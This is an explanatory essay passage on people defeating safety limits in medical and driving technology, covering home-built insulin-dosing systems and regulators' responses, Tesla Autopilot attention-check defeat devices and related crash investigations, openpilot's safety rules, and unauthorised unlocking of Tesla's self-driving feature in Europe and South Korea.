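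The slogan #WeAreNotWaiting dates from 2013, when diabetes advocates and developers met at Stanford University. Howard Look, who helped coin it, founded the non-profit company Tidepool that year, and his daughter later used Loop. Around the same time, a father built a device that connected his daughter's pump to an iPhone, and a software engineer then wrote the original Loop, according to the trade news site MedTech Dive. By 2015, OpenAPS, AndroidAPS and Loop were all available.

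The early systems needed older Medtronic pumps, which accepted unsecured commands that pumps with later software rejected. Many of these older pumps were out of warranty, and Medtronic had not designed them to be controlled by a phone. Regulators and manufacturers therefore had to respond to both an unreviewed program that set insulin doses and an insecure pump that delivered them.

### A warning without a ban

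On 17 May 2019 the FDA warned patients and clinicians about unauthorised glucose sensors, pumps and automated dosing systems, after receiving a report of an overdose. The FDA said such devices could give inaccurate glucose readings or unsafe doses. Mulero (2019) reports in *Patient Use of Unapproved Diabetes Management Devices Poses Insulin Dosing Risks* that the agency also questioned whether patients fully understood the risks.

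The FDA treated companies and patients differently. It accused some manufacturers of illegally marketing parts it had not reviewed, including software that converts the raw signal from an approved sensor into a glucose value. According to MedTech Dive, the agency said patients were combining devices that nobody had designed or tested to work together, sometimes to save money and sometimes from preference. It only advised patients. Courtney Lias, an FDA official quoted by AARP (2019), told them to use authorised devices and follow the manufacturers' instructions.

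The warning did not forbid anyone to build or use a system for themselves. The FDA's authority mainly covers devices that people make and sell for others to use. No company sells OpenAPS, and each user has to assemble their own, so *Efficient Closed Loop Simulation of Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas Systems* describes it as unregulated by the FDA or any other authority.

JDRF, a charity that funds research on type 1 diabetes, called the warning "not unexpected" and said it would go on supporting home-built systems. It encouraged users to report problems and to weigh the risks and benefits for themselves.

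There is little sign that the FDA's warning reduced the number of users. Two years later Braune and colleagues put the worldwide total at over 10,000 and rising, though it might have grown faster without the warning. The warning had a clearer effect on advice about equipment. The consensus group cited it when recommending that people run automated dosing only with sensors that meet the FDA's standard for interoperable sensors, wherever those are on sale. This change was useful because the overdose had involved an unauthorised sensor system.

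### The recall of the pumps that made it possible

Six weeks after the warning, on 27 June 2019, Medtronic recalled the older pumps. The FDA's *Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks* (2019) explains that an unauthorised person nearby could connect to one wirelessly and change its settings. The pump might then deliver too much insulin or none. Medtronic could not fix the weakness with an update, so it offered replacement pumps. According to the American Hospital Association, an estimated 4,000 patients in the United States were using the affected models.

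The FDA knew of no patient who had been harmed in this way, but Suzanne Schwartz, a deputy director at the agency, said in a statement published by The Hospitalist that the risk of harm was significant if the weakness remained. The FDA told patients waiting for a replacement to connect their pumps only to Medtronic's own devices and software. Anyone using a home-built system would have had to switch it off immediately to follow that advice.

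The recalled pumps and the pumps that home-builders relied on were largely the same. Every older Medtronic model that Braune and colleagues list as compatible with open-source programs also appears in the recall notice, with the same limits on software version. The lists overlap because home-builders relied on the flaw that prompted the recall, which was that the pumps accepted unsecured commands. Such a pump cannot reliably distinguish its owner's phone from a stranger's transmitter, so a replacement that blocked strangers would also block the owner's program.

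How much a patient lost by accepting the replacement therefore depended on how they used the old pump. Patients who controlled it by hand gave up very little and were no longer exposed to an attack, but those whose program adjusted the dose all night would lose that automation unless they could get another system. They would be giving up a benefit they could see in their glucose readings to avoid an attack that had no known victims and required the attacker to be close by. So keeping the old pump could be reasonable, but it meant relying on ageing equipment that the manufacturer no longer supported, and a mechanical failure was probably more likely than an attack.

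Whether better security shuts out a pump's owner depends largely on whom the manufacturer allows to connect. A pump could accept remote commands only from a device its owner had approved, much as a phone connects only to headphones its owner has paired. Braune and colleagues recommended that manufacturers let users send secure commands to modern pumps under warranty. Some manufacturers already sell pumps that work with open-source programs. According to a clinician-news report in The Hospitalist, people in Europe, Asia and Australia can use such pumps under warranty.

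The recall protected patients who exchanged their pumps, but people kept building their own systems, and many of the old pumps stayed in use. More than six years later, *The Clinician's Guide to Understanding Open-Source AID Systems* (Downs, 2025) still described older Medtronic models as widely used. A contributor to a users' newsletter (Loop and Learn, 2025) reported running an open-source program with five different pumps in two weeks, two of them recalled models.

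### Abbott's copyright notice

In 2019 Abbott used copyright law to demand that GitHub, a website where programmers share code, take down a modification to the app for its FreeStyle Libre sensor. The modification let other apps on the same phone, such as xDrip, read the sensor's data. xDrip draws more detailed charts, predicts glucose and can pass readings to a dosing program. Abbott's notice described the modified app as an unauthorised derivative work and objected to instructions for getting round its technical protections, according to Techdirt's *Abbott Laboratories Sends Heavy-Handed Copyright Threat To Shut Down Diabetes Community Tool*.

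Techdirt, a site critical of strict copyright enforcement, argued that Abbott was attacking people who made its product more useful. A diabetes blog that had publicised the code said European law allowed users to analyse the app to connect it with another program.

It is unclear whether the code removed a safety limit. Keeping glucose readings inside one app could prevent harm, because it stops unreviewed software from using them to calculate a dose. In the passages Techdirt quotes, however, Abbott complains of copying and circumvention and doesn't mention danger to patients. Abbott may have had a safety reason and still chosen the legal argument that works fastest, but users had little cause to think the company was protecting them.

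The notice got the code removed from GitHub. It cut the sensor off from home-built systems only briefly, if at all, since the consensus group's 2021 table lists the FreeStyle Libre 2 as compatible with AndroidAPS. The notice did not make the readings safer, whereas a supported way to export them might have.

### Approving the parts separately

The FDA warned patients against unauthorised combinations while making authorised ones easier to produce. Most automated systems had come from a company, or a closed partnership, that chose the sensor, pump and program. Developing all three and getting them reviewed is slow and expensive, so the FDA defined a category for each part: an interoperable sensor, a pump that can take commands from an outside controller, and a controller that works with both. A company can have one part reviewed against a published standard, then combine it with reviewed parts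 from other companies.

This answered the FDA's complaint that nobody had tested home-built combinations. It also offered users a legal way to choose a pump and a sensor separately, which many wanted. In *Open source automated insulin delivery* (2019), Oliver, Reddy and colleagues counted only one sensor and two pumps that met the new standards at the end of that year, and no standard yet existed for the controller. Two of the five contributors worked for device companies, and they acknowledged that manufacturers of interoperable products were more interested in commercial partnerships than in open-source development.

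The categories allow companies to cooperate but do not require them to. Braune and colleagues point out that no authority can make a pump manufacturer accept another organisation's controller.

### What clinicians should do

Doctors and nurses had to decide how to treat patients who were already using these systems. In 2018 the German Diabetes Association commissioned a legal opinion, which Oliver and colleagues summarise. The lawyers concluded that building a system for oneself was not a crime under German law, but that clinicians should explain the dangers, record that they had done so and clearly distance themselves from the system. Training patients to use one could expose a clinician to liability. Charities in Britain and Australia were less severe: they declined to endorse the systems but wanted users to have proper medical support.

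The consensus statement, which appeared online in November 2021 and in print in January 2022, moved further towards active support. Its contributors included 44 health professionals and four legal experts from more than 20 countries, and the International Diabetes Federation endorsed it. Braune and colleagues ask clinicians to do the following:

- explain that open-source systems are unregulated, and discuss approved alternatives as well;
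- respect the patient's choice, and keep providing the approved pump and sensor even if the patient intends to connect them to an open-source program;
- review glucose data and help with settings, or refer the patient to someone who can;
- document these discussions and report any harm to the authorities.

The second duty matters because a clinic that withdrew a patient's pump or sensor would prevent the patient from building a system at home, or push them towards second-hand equipment. The group did not recommend open-source systems over commercial ones for everyone, and it told clinicians to obey local law, so a German doctor still had reason to be cautious.

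The statement is weaker evidence of safety because eight of its 12 named authors had personal experience with open-source AID, which gave them expertise but also a reason to favour it. They also called the systems safe and effective before any randomised trial had reported. The following year, the New Zealand trial supported their claim about glucose control, but it was too small to establish how often rare injuries occur.

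The American Diabetes Association (ADA) now gives similar advice. Its 2026 standards of care, published in late 2025, tell clinicians to "support and provide diabetes management advice" to people using open-source systems. The association had already raised its evidence grade for this recommendation from E (expert opinion) to B, which requires supporting studies. Close Concerns' *ADA publishes 2026 Standards of Care* reports that the new edition adds results from a multicentre randomised trial and large real-world studies. A passage that Loop and Learn quotes also advises clinicians to help patients tune the Loop and OpenAPS algorithms, which it calls "safe and effective technologies". Diabetes Canada similarly tells clinicians to support whichever method of insulin delivery a patient chooses.

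Neither association is a regulator, so their support is not FDA authorisation. According to Downs, American clinicians therefore do not prescribe an open-source program, but they can help a patient use one safely. This is probably the most valuable change for patients, because those who can discuss their system openly are more likely to get wrong settings corrected. Users have compiled a list of supportive professionals, which reached 400 entries in December 2025. Support still seems to vary from clinic to clinic, since so many people find the list useful.

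Reporting of injuries has improved less. When a commercial device harms someone, the manufacturer is often the first to hear of it and must inform the regulator, but a volunteer project has no manufacturer to do this. Oliver and colleagues wrote in 2019 that severe hypoglycaemia had "without doubt" occurred among users, and that no mechanism existed for reporting it. Braune and colleagues replied, in effect, that patients and clinicians can use the same official channels as for any other device. This is true, but reporting then depends on individuals who may not know these channels are open to them.

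### From Loop to an authorised product

Tidepool set out to turn Loop into a product that the FDA would authorise. In 2018 it hired some of the people who had worked on Loop, and it helped to recruit users for the observational study of the home-built version. The Helmsley Charitable Trust and JDRF contributed $6 million. Tidepool applied in 2020, and in January 2023 the FDA cleared Tidepool Loop for people aged six and over with type 1 diabetes.

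People who had gone against the manufacturers' instructions supplied much of the evidence for an authorised version of the algorithm. The FDA did not approve their existing systems, but it accepted that data from home use could help show whether the algorithm worked. Regulators rarely adopt something that users built by bypassing a manufacturer's restrictions.

At first the clearance had little practical use because no authorised pump worked with the program. The only interoperable pumps on the market had clearance to work with their own manufacturers' controllers. Insulet and Medtronic had been Tidepool's development partners, but neither stayed for the launch. Medtronic stopped work on a compatible pump, and Insulet concentrated on selling its own automated system, MedTech Dive reported. Both companies had competing products, so they probably had little to gain from helping another controller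 reach the market. Tidepool was too small to pressure them. Its annual revenue was about $8 million, roughly 1% of the revenue of Tandem, another pump manufacturer.

The pump eventually came from Deka, an engineering firm that developed twiist, a system that combines Deka's own pump with Tidepool's algorithm. The FDA cleared twiist in 2024, MedTech Dive reported. Sequel Med Tech, which sells the system, made it available across the United States after a limited launch, according to HME News' *Sequel Med Tech's twiist now available nationwide*.

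The authorised version has limits that home-built Loop lacked. The makers of twiist say the original lacked the "guardrails, in-app education, and safety features" that Tidepool added. One guardrail restricts settings to permitted ranges. The program can raise, lower or stop background insulin by itself, but it must ask the user to confirm a correction dose. Twiist also requires a prescription, and its instructions exclude people who cannot count carbohydrates adequately or manage their diabetes day to day.

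These restrictions may exclude many of the people who built their own systems. Tidepool based its six-month results on data from 175 participants in the Loop study who were at least six years old, used one of two named insulins, and kept their settings inside the company's permitted ranges at least 90% of the time. The published analysis of the same study covered 558 people. Missing data could account for some of the difference, but many home users were probably too young, used another insulin, or preferred settings that the authorised version would not allow.

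Clearance still has advantages. A twiist user has a company to call, a pump under warranty and a secure connection between the pump and the program. If something goes wrong, a manufacturer has to report it. But the user does not get the free choice of pump that Tidepool originally promised. The program reached the market because one manufacturer built a pump for it, while the larger manufacturers kept theirs closed.

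### Who still builds their own

Nobody knows how many people use home-built systems in 2026. A Canadian study of children, *Open-source automated insulin delivery shows comparable glycemic outcomes*, cites 3,262 self-reported users worldwide by March 2024 and adds that the true number is probably higher. Downs refers to tens of thousands. The first figure predates the sale of twiist, and neither figure shows whether this authorised version of Loop has drawn people away from the original.

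Some people still have no suitable authorised system. The Canadian study lists high cost, regulatory hurdles, restrictions on which hardware and software work together, and slow product development among the reasons families turn to open-source programs. Twiist is not authorised for children under six. Pregnant women need lower glucose than usual, but nearly all FDA-cleared systems aim for levels above those doctors recommend in pregnancy. The one system the FDA has approved for pregnancy was not on sale in the United States when the Close Concerns summary appeared.

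Others could use a commercial product but prefer to build their own. They may want a particular pump, a setting outside the permitted range or, as Lal and colleagues describe, a system that can run without meal announcements. Open-source developers can also release improvements faster, because regulators do not have to review each one first. At a 2025 developer gathering in Vancouver, contributors discussed making Trio, a newer open-source program, adjust for changes in insulin needs over the menstrual cycle. The German woman was trying to solve the same problem by entering meals she had not eaten.

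When the FDA cleared Tidepool Loop, Look said that it was for people who did not want to build a system themselves or who wanted the reassurance of a prescription. He predicted that there would always be a thriving community of people who built their own. In Vancouver, one speaker argued that the algorithms were now good enough and that the community should shift its focus to reaching people in new parts of the world. According to Loop and Learn, another developer was reverse engineering the wireless connection of a newer commercial pump and had already paired it with Trio. The next step was to add the remaining commands and the safety checks.

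## Defeating the checks on a driver's attention

A driver who disables the checks on their own attention endangers passengers, other motorists and pedestrians as well as themselves, whereas a fault in a home-built insulin system mostly endangers the person wearing it.

Checks on a driver's attention are part of partial automation, which both steers a car and controls its speed but needs a driver to supervise. Most of the evidence concerns Tesla's version, Autopilot. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, class such systems as convenience features and warn against assuming that they prevent crashes as automatic emergency braking does.

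### Why the driver has to keep watching

Partial automation can hold a lane on a motorway for long periods but has trouble with many common road features, according to *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Sometimes Autopilot switches itself off because it can't handle a situation, and the driver has to take over at once. At other times it fails to react to an obstacle and gives no sign that anything is wrong, so only someone watching the road can tell.

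Long stretches without trouble make it harder for drivers to keep watching. Drivers in the IIHS study were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with Volvo's system as they were at the start. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove without assistance.

Carmakers measure behaviour that usually accompanies attention, because no sensor can measure attention directly. Some cars have a touch sensor in the steering wheel. Others, including the Teslas that Mueller and colleagues studied, measure torque, the turning force on the wheel. A torque sensor may not detect a hand that rests on the wheel without moving it, but it will detect a knee that nudges the wheel.

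Cameras that track the driver's eyes or head measure attention more directly, because a driver who is looking at a phone can't be watching the road. But they can't detect whether a driver who is facing forward is thinking about driving, and sometimes they can't capture the eyes. Trained annotators who reviewed cabin video from the Tesla study could not code where the driver was looking in about a third of the ordinary alerts, partly because of darkness and sunglasses. An infrared camera, like the one in General Motors' Super Cruise system, should work better at night.

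If the driver fails the check, the car responds in stages. The 2020 Tesla Model 3 first displayed a small icon and a flashing blue light to prompt the driver to turn the wheel slightly. If the driver did nothing for about 15 seconds, the icon turned red and a tone sounded. Eventually the car sounded a continuous tone, slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. The timing varied with conditions, but the longest sequence in the study lasted 38 seconds. At 70 miles an hour, a car covers about 470 metres in the first 15 seconds.

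### The Autopilot Buddy and its successors

The Autopilot Buddy, a $199 magnetic attachment for a Tesla's steering wheel, imitated the pressure of a driver's hands so the car gave fewer warnings. Fortune's *Device That Fools Tesla's Autopilot Is in Government's Crosshairs* reports that its sellers called it a "nag reduction device" but said on their website that it was for track use only. Few drivers need lane-keeping help on a private track, so the disclaimer was probably there to protect the sellers.

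On 19 June 2018 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, announced that it had sent the company a cease-and-desist letter. The company had until 29 June to certify that it had ended all US marketing, sales and distribution. NHTSA (2018) said the product disabled an important safeguard and could put customers and other road users at risk. The agency could act because it regulates aftermarket devices as motor vehicle equipment. Like the FDA a year later, it acted against a seller, not individual users.

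The sellers stopped taking American orders but kept selling abroad. The letter also didn't make the check harder to trick, so anyone could bring out a similar product.

In April 2021, engineers at the product-testing organisation Consumer Reports (2021) defeated the check in a Tesla Model Y by simulating the weight of a hand on the wheel. The car drove up and down a lane with nobody in the driver's seat and gave no warning. The test took place on a closed half-mile track with safety crews standing by, and the car never exceeded 30 miles an hour. It came days after a fatal crash in Texas in which police believed the driver's seat had been empty, but Consumer Reports said its test gave no specific insight into that crash. The organisation suggested that Tesla could at least use the weight sensor already in the driver's seat to check that someone was there.

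Within weeks, an accessory company began selling a wheel weight, then withdrew it and promised to destroy its stock, according to Teslarati's *Third-party Tesla accessory store begins sale of Autopilot steering wheel cheat device*. In late May, the owner of a new Model Y posted release notes saying that the camera above the mirror could now detect inattention while Autopilot was on. A camera makes a wheel weight less useful because the driver also has to look attentive.

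In July 2023 the Washington Post found weights still on sale on large shopping sites, where sellers described them as phone holders, safety hammers or a remedy for shoulder pain. Such disguises make the weights hard to keep off a marketplace. Amazon and Alibaba said they had removed the listings after the newspaper asked about them, according to passages from the article quoted by the blog Balloon Juice (2023). The Post reported that the weights were not illegal, although a US rule restricts making safety equipment inoperative.

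The newspaper linked their popularity to the spread of Tesla's more advanced software, Full Self-Driving, which had gone from about 12,000 cars to more than 400,000 in a year. That software also required driver supervision. Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told the Post that customers heard Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, say the car was supposed to drive itself, and behaved accordingly. Drivers who believe that will see reminders to pay attention as pointless.

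Newer devices are electronic and defeat the steering-wheel check but leave the camera working. Jalopnik's *Tesla Autopilot Safety Defeat Device Only Works On U.S. Market Teslas*, which draws on an investigation by another car site, The Drive, reports that retailers had been selling them for at least a year. Owners outside the United States and Canada say the devices do not work on their cars. Their claims come from internet forum posts rather than tests, and nobody outside Tesla seems to know the reason for the difference. If the owners are right, Tesla already has a version of the check that resists these devices and has not given it to its North American customers.

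### How drivers adapt to reminders

Most drivers never buy a device to defeat the attention check, but many learn to satisfy it while doing something else. Mueller and colleagues lent each of 14 people who had never used partial automation a 2020 Model 3 for a month. Cameras recorded the drivers' faces and hands, the display and the road. The researchers analysed each attention alert and the ten seconds before and after it.

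The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 alerts, or about one every three miles. All but 72 ended at the first stage. Over the month, the drivers set off more alerts but let fewer of them escalate:

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage alerts per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated alerts per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Share of alerts that began with a hand already on the wheel | 80% | 43% |

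The drivers had learned how long they could ignore the road before the warnings became unpleasant. Around the first-stage alerts, the share of time they had no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first week and the fourth. They also spent more time looking away from the road and doing things unrelated to driving.

Only four drivers received the harshest penalty, a lockout, and one of them had 12 of the 16 lockouts. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week of the month to one in the last, which suggests that people change their behaviour to avoid them. Three of the four drivers tried to switch Autopilot back on after a lockout, in two cases within two seconds.

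IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes a study of 29 people who drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The researchers divided them into three groups because Volvo updated the software during the study. All three groups ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with the automation on than without it. Drivers in the group with the newest attention reminders were distracted for more than 30% of the time they used the automation.

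Both studies were small, and neither measured crashes. Twelve of the 14 Tesla drivers were men, and Tesla changed the software several times during the study. It isn't clear that the adaptation made driving more dangerous, since the drivers' lapses became more frequent but the alerts ended sooner. Long lapses raise the risk of a crash, but IIHS points out that short ones could become so frequent that the moments of attention between them are of little use.

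The Tesla study also shows why an attentive driver might want a defeat device. Where the video was clear enough to tell, 52% of first-stage alerts began while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel. In eight of the nine lockouts that could be checked, the driver's hands were on the wheel when the warnings began. Such alerts are false alarms to a driver who is holding the wheel as instructed, and at this rate one came about every six miles. The German press operators had the same complaint about their guards. A check that recognised a resting hand would remove much of the drivers' complaint, but those who want to use their phones would still have a reason to defeat it.

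It is hard to say when satisfying the check becomes removing the limit. A driver who responds to an alert by looking up and nudging the wheel is using the system as intended. If the driver nudges it with a knee while still typing, the signal is false and works against the limit, like the German woman's false meals. Drivers used a knee or another part of the body to end 126 of the alerts, about 3%. Some of them may have been watching the road, and many who used their hands probably weren't. A wheel weight makes the same false signal permanent, so the driver no longer needs to notice the alert.

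### What is known about crashes

NHTSA's largest investigation of Autopilot was about inattentive drivers in general. The agency reviewed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023 and set aside about half for reasons such as insufficient data or another driver being at fault. The closing report, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), sorts the other 467 into three groups. In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. In 145, the car lost grip, usually on a wet road, and in 111, the driver had accidentally switched off the steering assistance.

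Thirteen of the 211 frontal crashes were fatal, killing 14 people. In 59 of the 109 cases where investigators could measure how long the hazard had been visible, an attentive driver would have seen it at least five seconds before impact. In 82% of the incidents where they could trace the driver's response, the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before the crash.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), a longer account of the same investigation, states that these drivers crashed even though they had met Tesla's criteria for engagement. The agency concluded that the criteria were too weak. A driver with a weight on the wheel would also have met them, and a record of force on the wheel probably cannot show what produced it. Some of the 467 crashes could therefore have involved a defeat device without the investigators knowing, but neither document mentions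 one, and the weak criteria are enough to explain the pattern.

In March 2023 a Tesla Model Y in North Carolina hit a 17-year-old who had just got off a school bus, a crash The Washington Post later listed among incidents that involved steering-wheel weights. The teenager was flown to hospital with life-threatening injuries, and two days later a spokesperson said the teenager was in good condition, according to Insurance Journal's *NC Authorities Trying to See if Tesla was in Autopilot* (2023). In its account of the crash, NHTSA said that an attentive driver would have seen both the bus and the teenager, but did not mention a weight. Even if the driver used one, it may not have caused the crash, since many drivers without a known device also failed to react to visible hazards.

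The other incident the Post listed caused no reported injury. In December 2022 Bavarian police followed a Tesla travelling at a steady 110 kilometres an hour while its driver lay back with his eyes closed. He woke after about 15 minutes, and officers found a steering-wheel weight in the footwell, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Driver Falls Asleep On Autobahn, Autopilot Drives For 15 Mins*. They also noted signs of drug use. Nobody reported seeing the weight on the wheel, but none of the American drivers' alert sequences lasted longer than 38 seconds, so something was probably satisfying the sensor. Without the weight, the car would probably have stopped or woken him within about a minute.

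In December 2023 Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 US cars with Autopilot because the system's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. The remedy, a software update, made the alerts larger in some models and suspended Autopilot for a week for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). In its own tests, NHTSA found no difference in when the warnings began.

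NHTSA opened a new inquiry in April 2024 into whether the recall had worked. By then it knew of 20 crashes in updated cars. Its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) adds that part of the remedy was optional and that drivers could easily reverse it. By January 2026, 98.8% of the recalled cars had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure does not measure whether drivers became more attentive, and the agency does not appear to have published a conclusion on that question.

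A suspension also works only if the car detects the inattention. Someone who tricks the steering-wheel check avoids the penalty unless the camera catches them, so harsher penalties could make a defeat device more attractive.

Federal regulators have since turned to the driving software itself. In spring 2026 NHTSA upgraded an investigation of Full Self-Driving that covers 3.2 million cars. The investigation began with crashes in fog and other poor visibility, where the system had failed to alert drivers to take over. A separate inquiry covers 58 incidents in which Teslas reportedly broke traffic laws. *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026) also reports that a Model 3 ran into a house in Katy, Texas, in June 2026 and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, but National Transportation Safety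 Board investigators found that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator to the floor. Early accounts of a crash can be wrong about what was controlling the car, so there is reason for caution about the North Carolina report too.

### openpilot, where users may change almost everything

Comma.ai, a company founded by the programmer George Hotz, invites people to modify openpilot, its open-source driver-assistance program, but forbids them to weaken certain limits. In 2016 Hotz was about to sell the Comma One, a $999 device that would let owners add automated driving to their cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration sent a letter threatening daily fines if the company put untested technology on the road. Hotz cancelled the product and that November released the software for free, with plans for building the hardware, according to Zaleski (2017), in *This Man Wants To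 Open Source Your Car*.

The letter stopped a sale, but the technology still reached the road in a form that left NHTSA with no finished product to inspect. Few drivers used it at first; Hotz counted 73 in 2017.

The company sets out three principles in comma.ai's *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*:

- The driver must pay attention at all times.
- The driver must be able to take back manual control immediately.
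- The car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react safely.

The program enforces each principle separately. A camera watches the driver, and a detector can check for hands on the wheel. A small interface device between the program and the car passes on commands only while cruise control is active, and it must stop passing them on when the driver presses the brake. It also limits how strongly the program can steer, brake or accelerate. The car's own limits on assistance commands still apply, just as an insulin pump ignores any command above its maximum.

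Venkat Krovi, a professor of automotive engineering at Clemson University, told Zaleski that it was hard to know how such a car would respond to a situation it had not encountered before. The company responds that these protections do not depend on the neural network that drives the car. Users may therefore change the network, the display, the tuning or the sensors. Even if the altered program drives badly, it can't steer violently or keep control after the driver brakes.

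For steering, comma.ai's *Safety* page quantifies the third principle, based on international standards. Even at the strongest steering the limits allow, the car needs at least 0.9 seconds to move 1 metre sideways. If the sideways acceleration is constant, that works out at about 2.5 metres per second squared, a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity.

An American motorway lane is about 3.7 metres wide and a typical car about 1.85, leaving roughly 0.9 metres on each side. A car in the middle of its lane could reach the line in slightly less than 0.9 seconds. That is barely enough time for a driver who is watching with their hands near the wheel, and too little for one reading a message. In the Tesla study, drivers took about three seconds on average to respond to an ordinary reminder, though they would surely react faster to a sudden swerve.

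The steering limit therefore protects people only if the driver is paying attention. The company's claim that doing nothing is always a safe option for a system of this kind also depends on an attentive driver. In many of the frontal crashes that NHTSA reviewed, neither the car nor the driver responded to an obstacle, so no restriction on sudden movements would have prevented those crashes.

This dependence explains why comma.ai prohibits forks, the modified copies of openpilot that other people maintain, from disabling or weakening driver monitoring as well as the steering limits. Developers who change the safety code must keep the full set of safety tests, add tests for their changes, and pass all of them. They also lose the right to use the openpilot trademark. If a fork breaks the rules, comma.ai bans the fork's developers and users from its servers.

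The ban has little effect on someone who works alone. The program and its safety checks run in the car, so a driver who weakens the monitoring in a private copy and never connects to the company's servers loses nothing needed for driving. Such a driver may also be hard to detect.

The threat of a ban has more force against developers who want other people to use their work. If a popular fork weakened the monitoring, its users would also lose access to the company's services. sunnypilot, another fork, has adopted the company's policy, and its *Prohibited Safety Modifications* says the project will also ban violators from its own channels. The threat may have contributed to that decision, but sunnypilot's developers may simply agree that the limits are sensible. Neither project's rules include a count of bans, so it isn't possible to tell how often people break them.

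To enforce its safety limits on drivers acting alone as well, comma.ai would probably have to lock the interface device so that it ran only safety code the company had approved. Outside developers would then no longer be able to change that code and show with tests that it still works.

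## Unlocking self-driving features where they are not approved

Tesla has much more power over its cars than comma.ai has over openpilot, because it can change their software remotely after selling them. In spring 2026, it used that power against owners who had switched on its most advanced driver assistance where regulators had not approved it.

Tesla calls the product Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. Unlike basic Autopilot, it can follow a route through city streets, turning at junctions and stopping at traffic lights, but the driver still has to supervise. In October 2026, Tesla renamed FSD "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe after Germany called the old name misleading, according to *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026).

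### A lock that depends on the country

Tom's Hardware's *South Korea clamps down on Tesla drivers* explains that Tesla builds the same computer into every car, whether or not the local authorities have approved the self-driving feature. Where they have not, a software lock keeps the feature off. This limit on place is unusual because Tesla wants to sell the feature everywhere and lifts the lock when a regulator agrees, so the lock mostly reflects a decision the regulator has not yet made.

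American regulators do not approve self-driving features before they go on sale. Carmakers certify for themselves that their cars meet federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can investigate afterwards. In the European Union, an authority has to approve the feature first. One member state can approve it for its own roads and others can then accept that decision, but EU-wide approval requires a vote of the member states.

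Under a trade agreement with the United States, South Korea exempts American-built cars that meet American standards from its safety certification, but Teslas built in China do not qualify. In April 2026, only 4,292 of the 180,684 Teslas in the country (2.4%) could lawfully use FSD, according to The Investor's *Only 2.4% of vehicles eligible, as 85 illegal activation attempts recorded*. All of them were Model S cars, Model X cars or Cybertrucks.

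The unauthorised devices connected to a car's internal data network and made its software treat the self-driving feature as permitted. They cost about €500, according to Electrek's *Tesla cracks down on FSD hacking devices, remotely shuts down access*. They sold well in Europe, where Tesla had repeatedly missed its expected approval dates.

Many buyers had already paid Tesla for the feature. Some Korean owners of Chinese-built cars had spent more than $6,000 on it, Electrek reports. Others had sued for refunds, and at a hearing in Seoul on 5 March they argued that the option might not work before their cars were scrapped. Tesla replied that regulation was the only obstacle and that it had never promised a date, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"Government Regulation Is the Issue"...Tesla Denies Responsibility*.

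Other buyers may have wanted to save money. Kim Pil-su, an automotive engineering professor at Daelim University, told The Investor that an American-built Tesla cost roughly 20 million won more than a Chinese-built one, and that FSD cost another 8 to 9 million. Getting FSD lawfully therefore cost up to 29 million won extra, or nearly $20,000.

### What Tesla did in April

Tesla's Korean subsidiary told the government in late March that it had found a weakness in its cars' software. On 31 March the transport ministry warned owners that unauthorised activation of self-driving features was clearly illegal, DigitalToday reported. The subsidiary and the ministry both treated the weakness as a cybersecurity threat, although the cars' owners were the ones exploiting it.

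In early April, owners in Europe, South Korea, China and Turkey reported that Tesla had detected the devices and remotely removed FSD, leaving them with basic Autopilot. A message in the car said "some driver assistance functions have been disabled for safety reasons", according to Carscoops. Teslarati's *Tesla hits FSD hackers with surprise move* quotes a longer version of the notice, in which Tesla promised a software update after which some features might return.

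In harsher emails, Tesla told owners that they were "100% liable for any accident that occurs" while using a device, and that it might refuse warranty repairs even if the device had not caused the damage. In China, Tesla notified some owners, including people who had bought FSD, that it had permanently banned them from using it. Electrek and Teslarati both report such bans, and Teslarati adds that Tesla gave no refunds.

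Nobody has published a reliable worldwide count of the modified cars. Bartosz Hernas, one of the owners who lost the feature, puts the number affected at about 800 but does not say how he got that figure.

By June the owners Tesla had caught could not get updates to FSD either, according to *Tesla FSD CAN Bus Hack Crackdown* (2026), a blog post from BASENOR, which sells Tesla accessories. At the end of August, BASENOR's *Tesla Reactivating FSD for Users Banned Over CAN Bus Hacks* (2026) reported that Tesla appeared to be restoring access. It relied on a single post on the social network X, dated 28 August, and noted that Tesla had said nothing publicly. The restoration is unconfirmed, and even if the post was right about a few owners, it would not show that Tesla had lifted the bans in general.

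### South Korea's police cases

South Korea went further than any other country in treating the owners as suspects. In April, the ministry asked the national police to investigate. Soon afterwards, Park Yong-gap, a member of parliament, released data listing 85 attempted activations up to 28 April. That is about one for every 2,000 Teslas that could not lawfully use the feature, not counting undetected attempts.

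On 27 October police in Seoul announced that they had referred 80 owners to prosecutors and seized 21 devices. They had arrested none of the owners, according to Schock (2026), in *Schwarzfahrer: Tesla-Fahrer knacken Full-Self-Driving-Sperre*. Some had bought a device abroad, and one, an IT worker, had built his own. The referral left prosecutors to decide what to do with each suspect. The figure of 80 does not update the earlier 85, which counts attempts rather than people.

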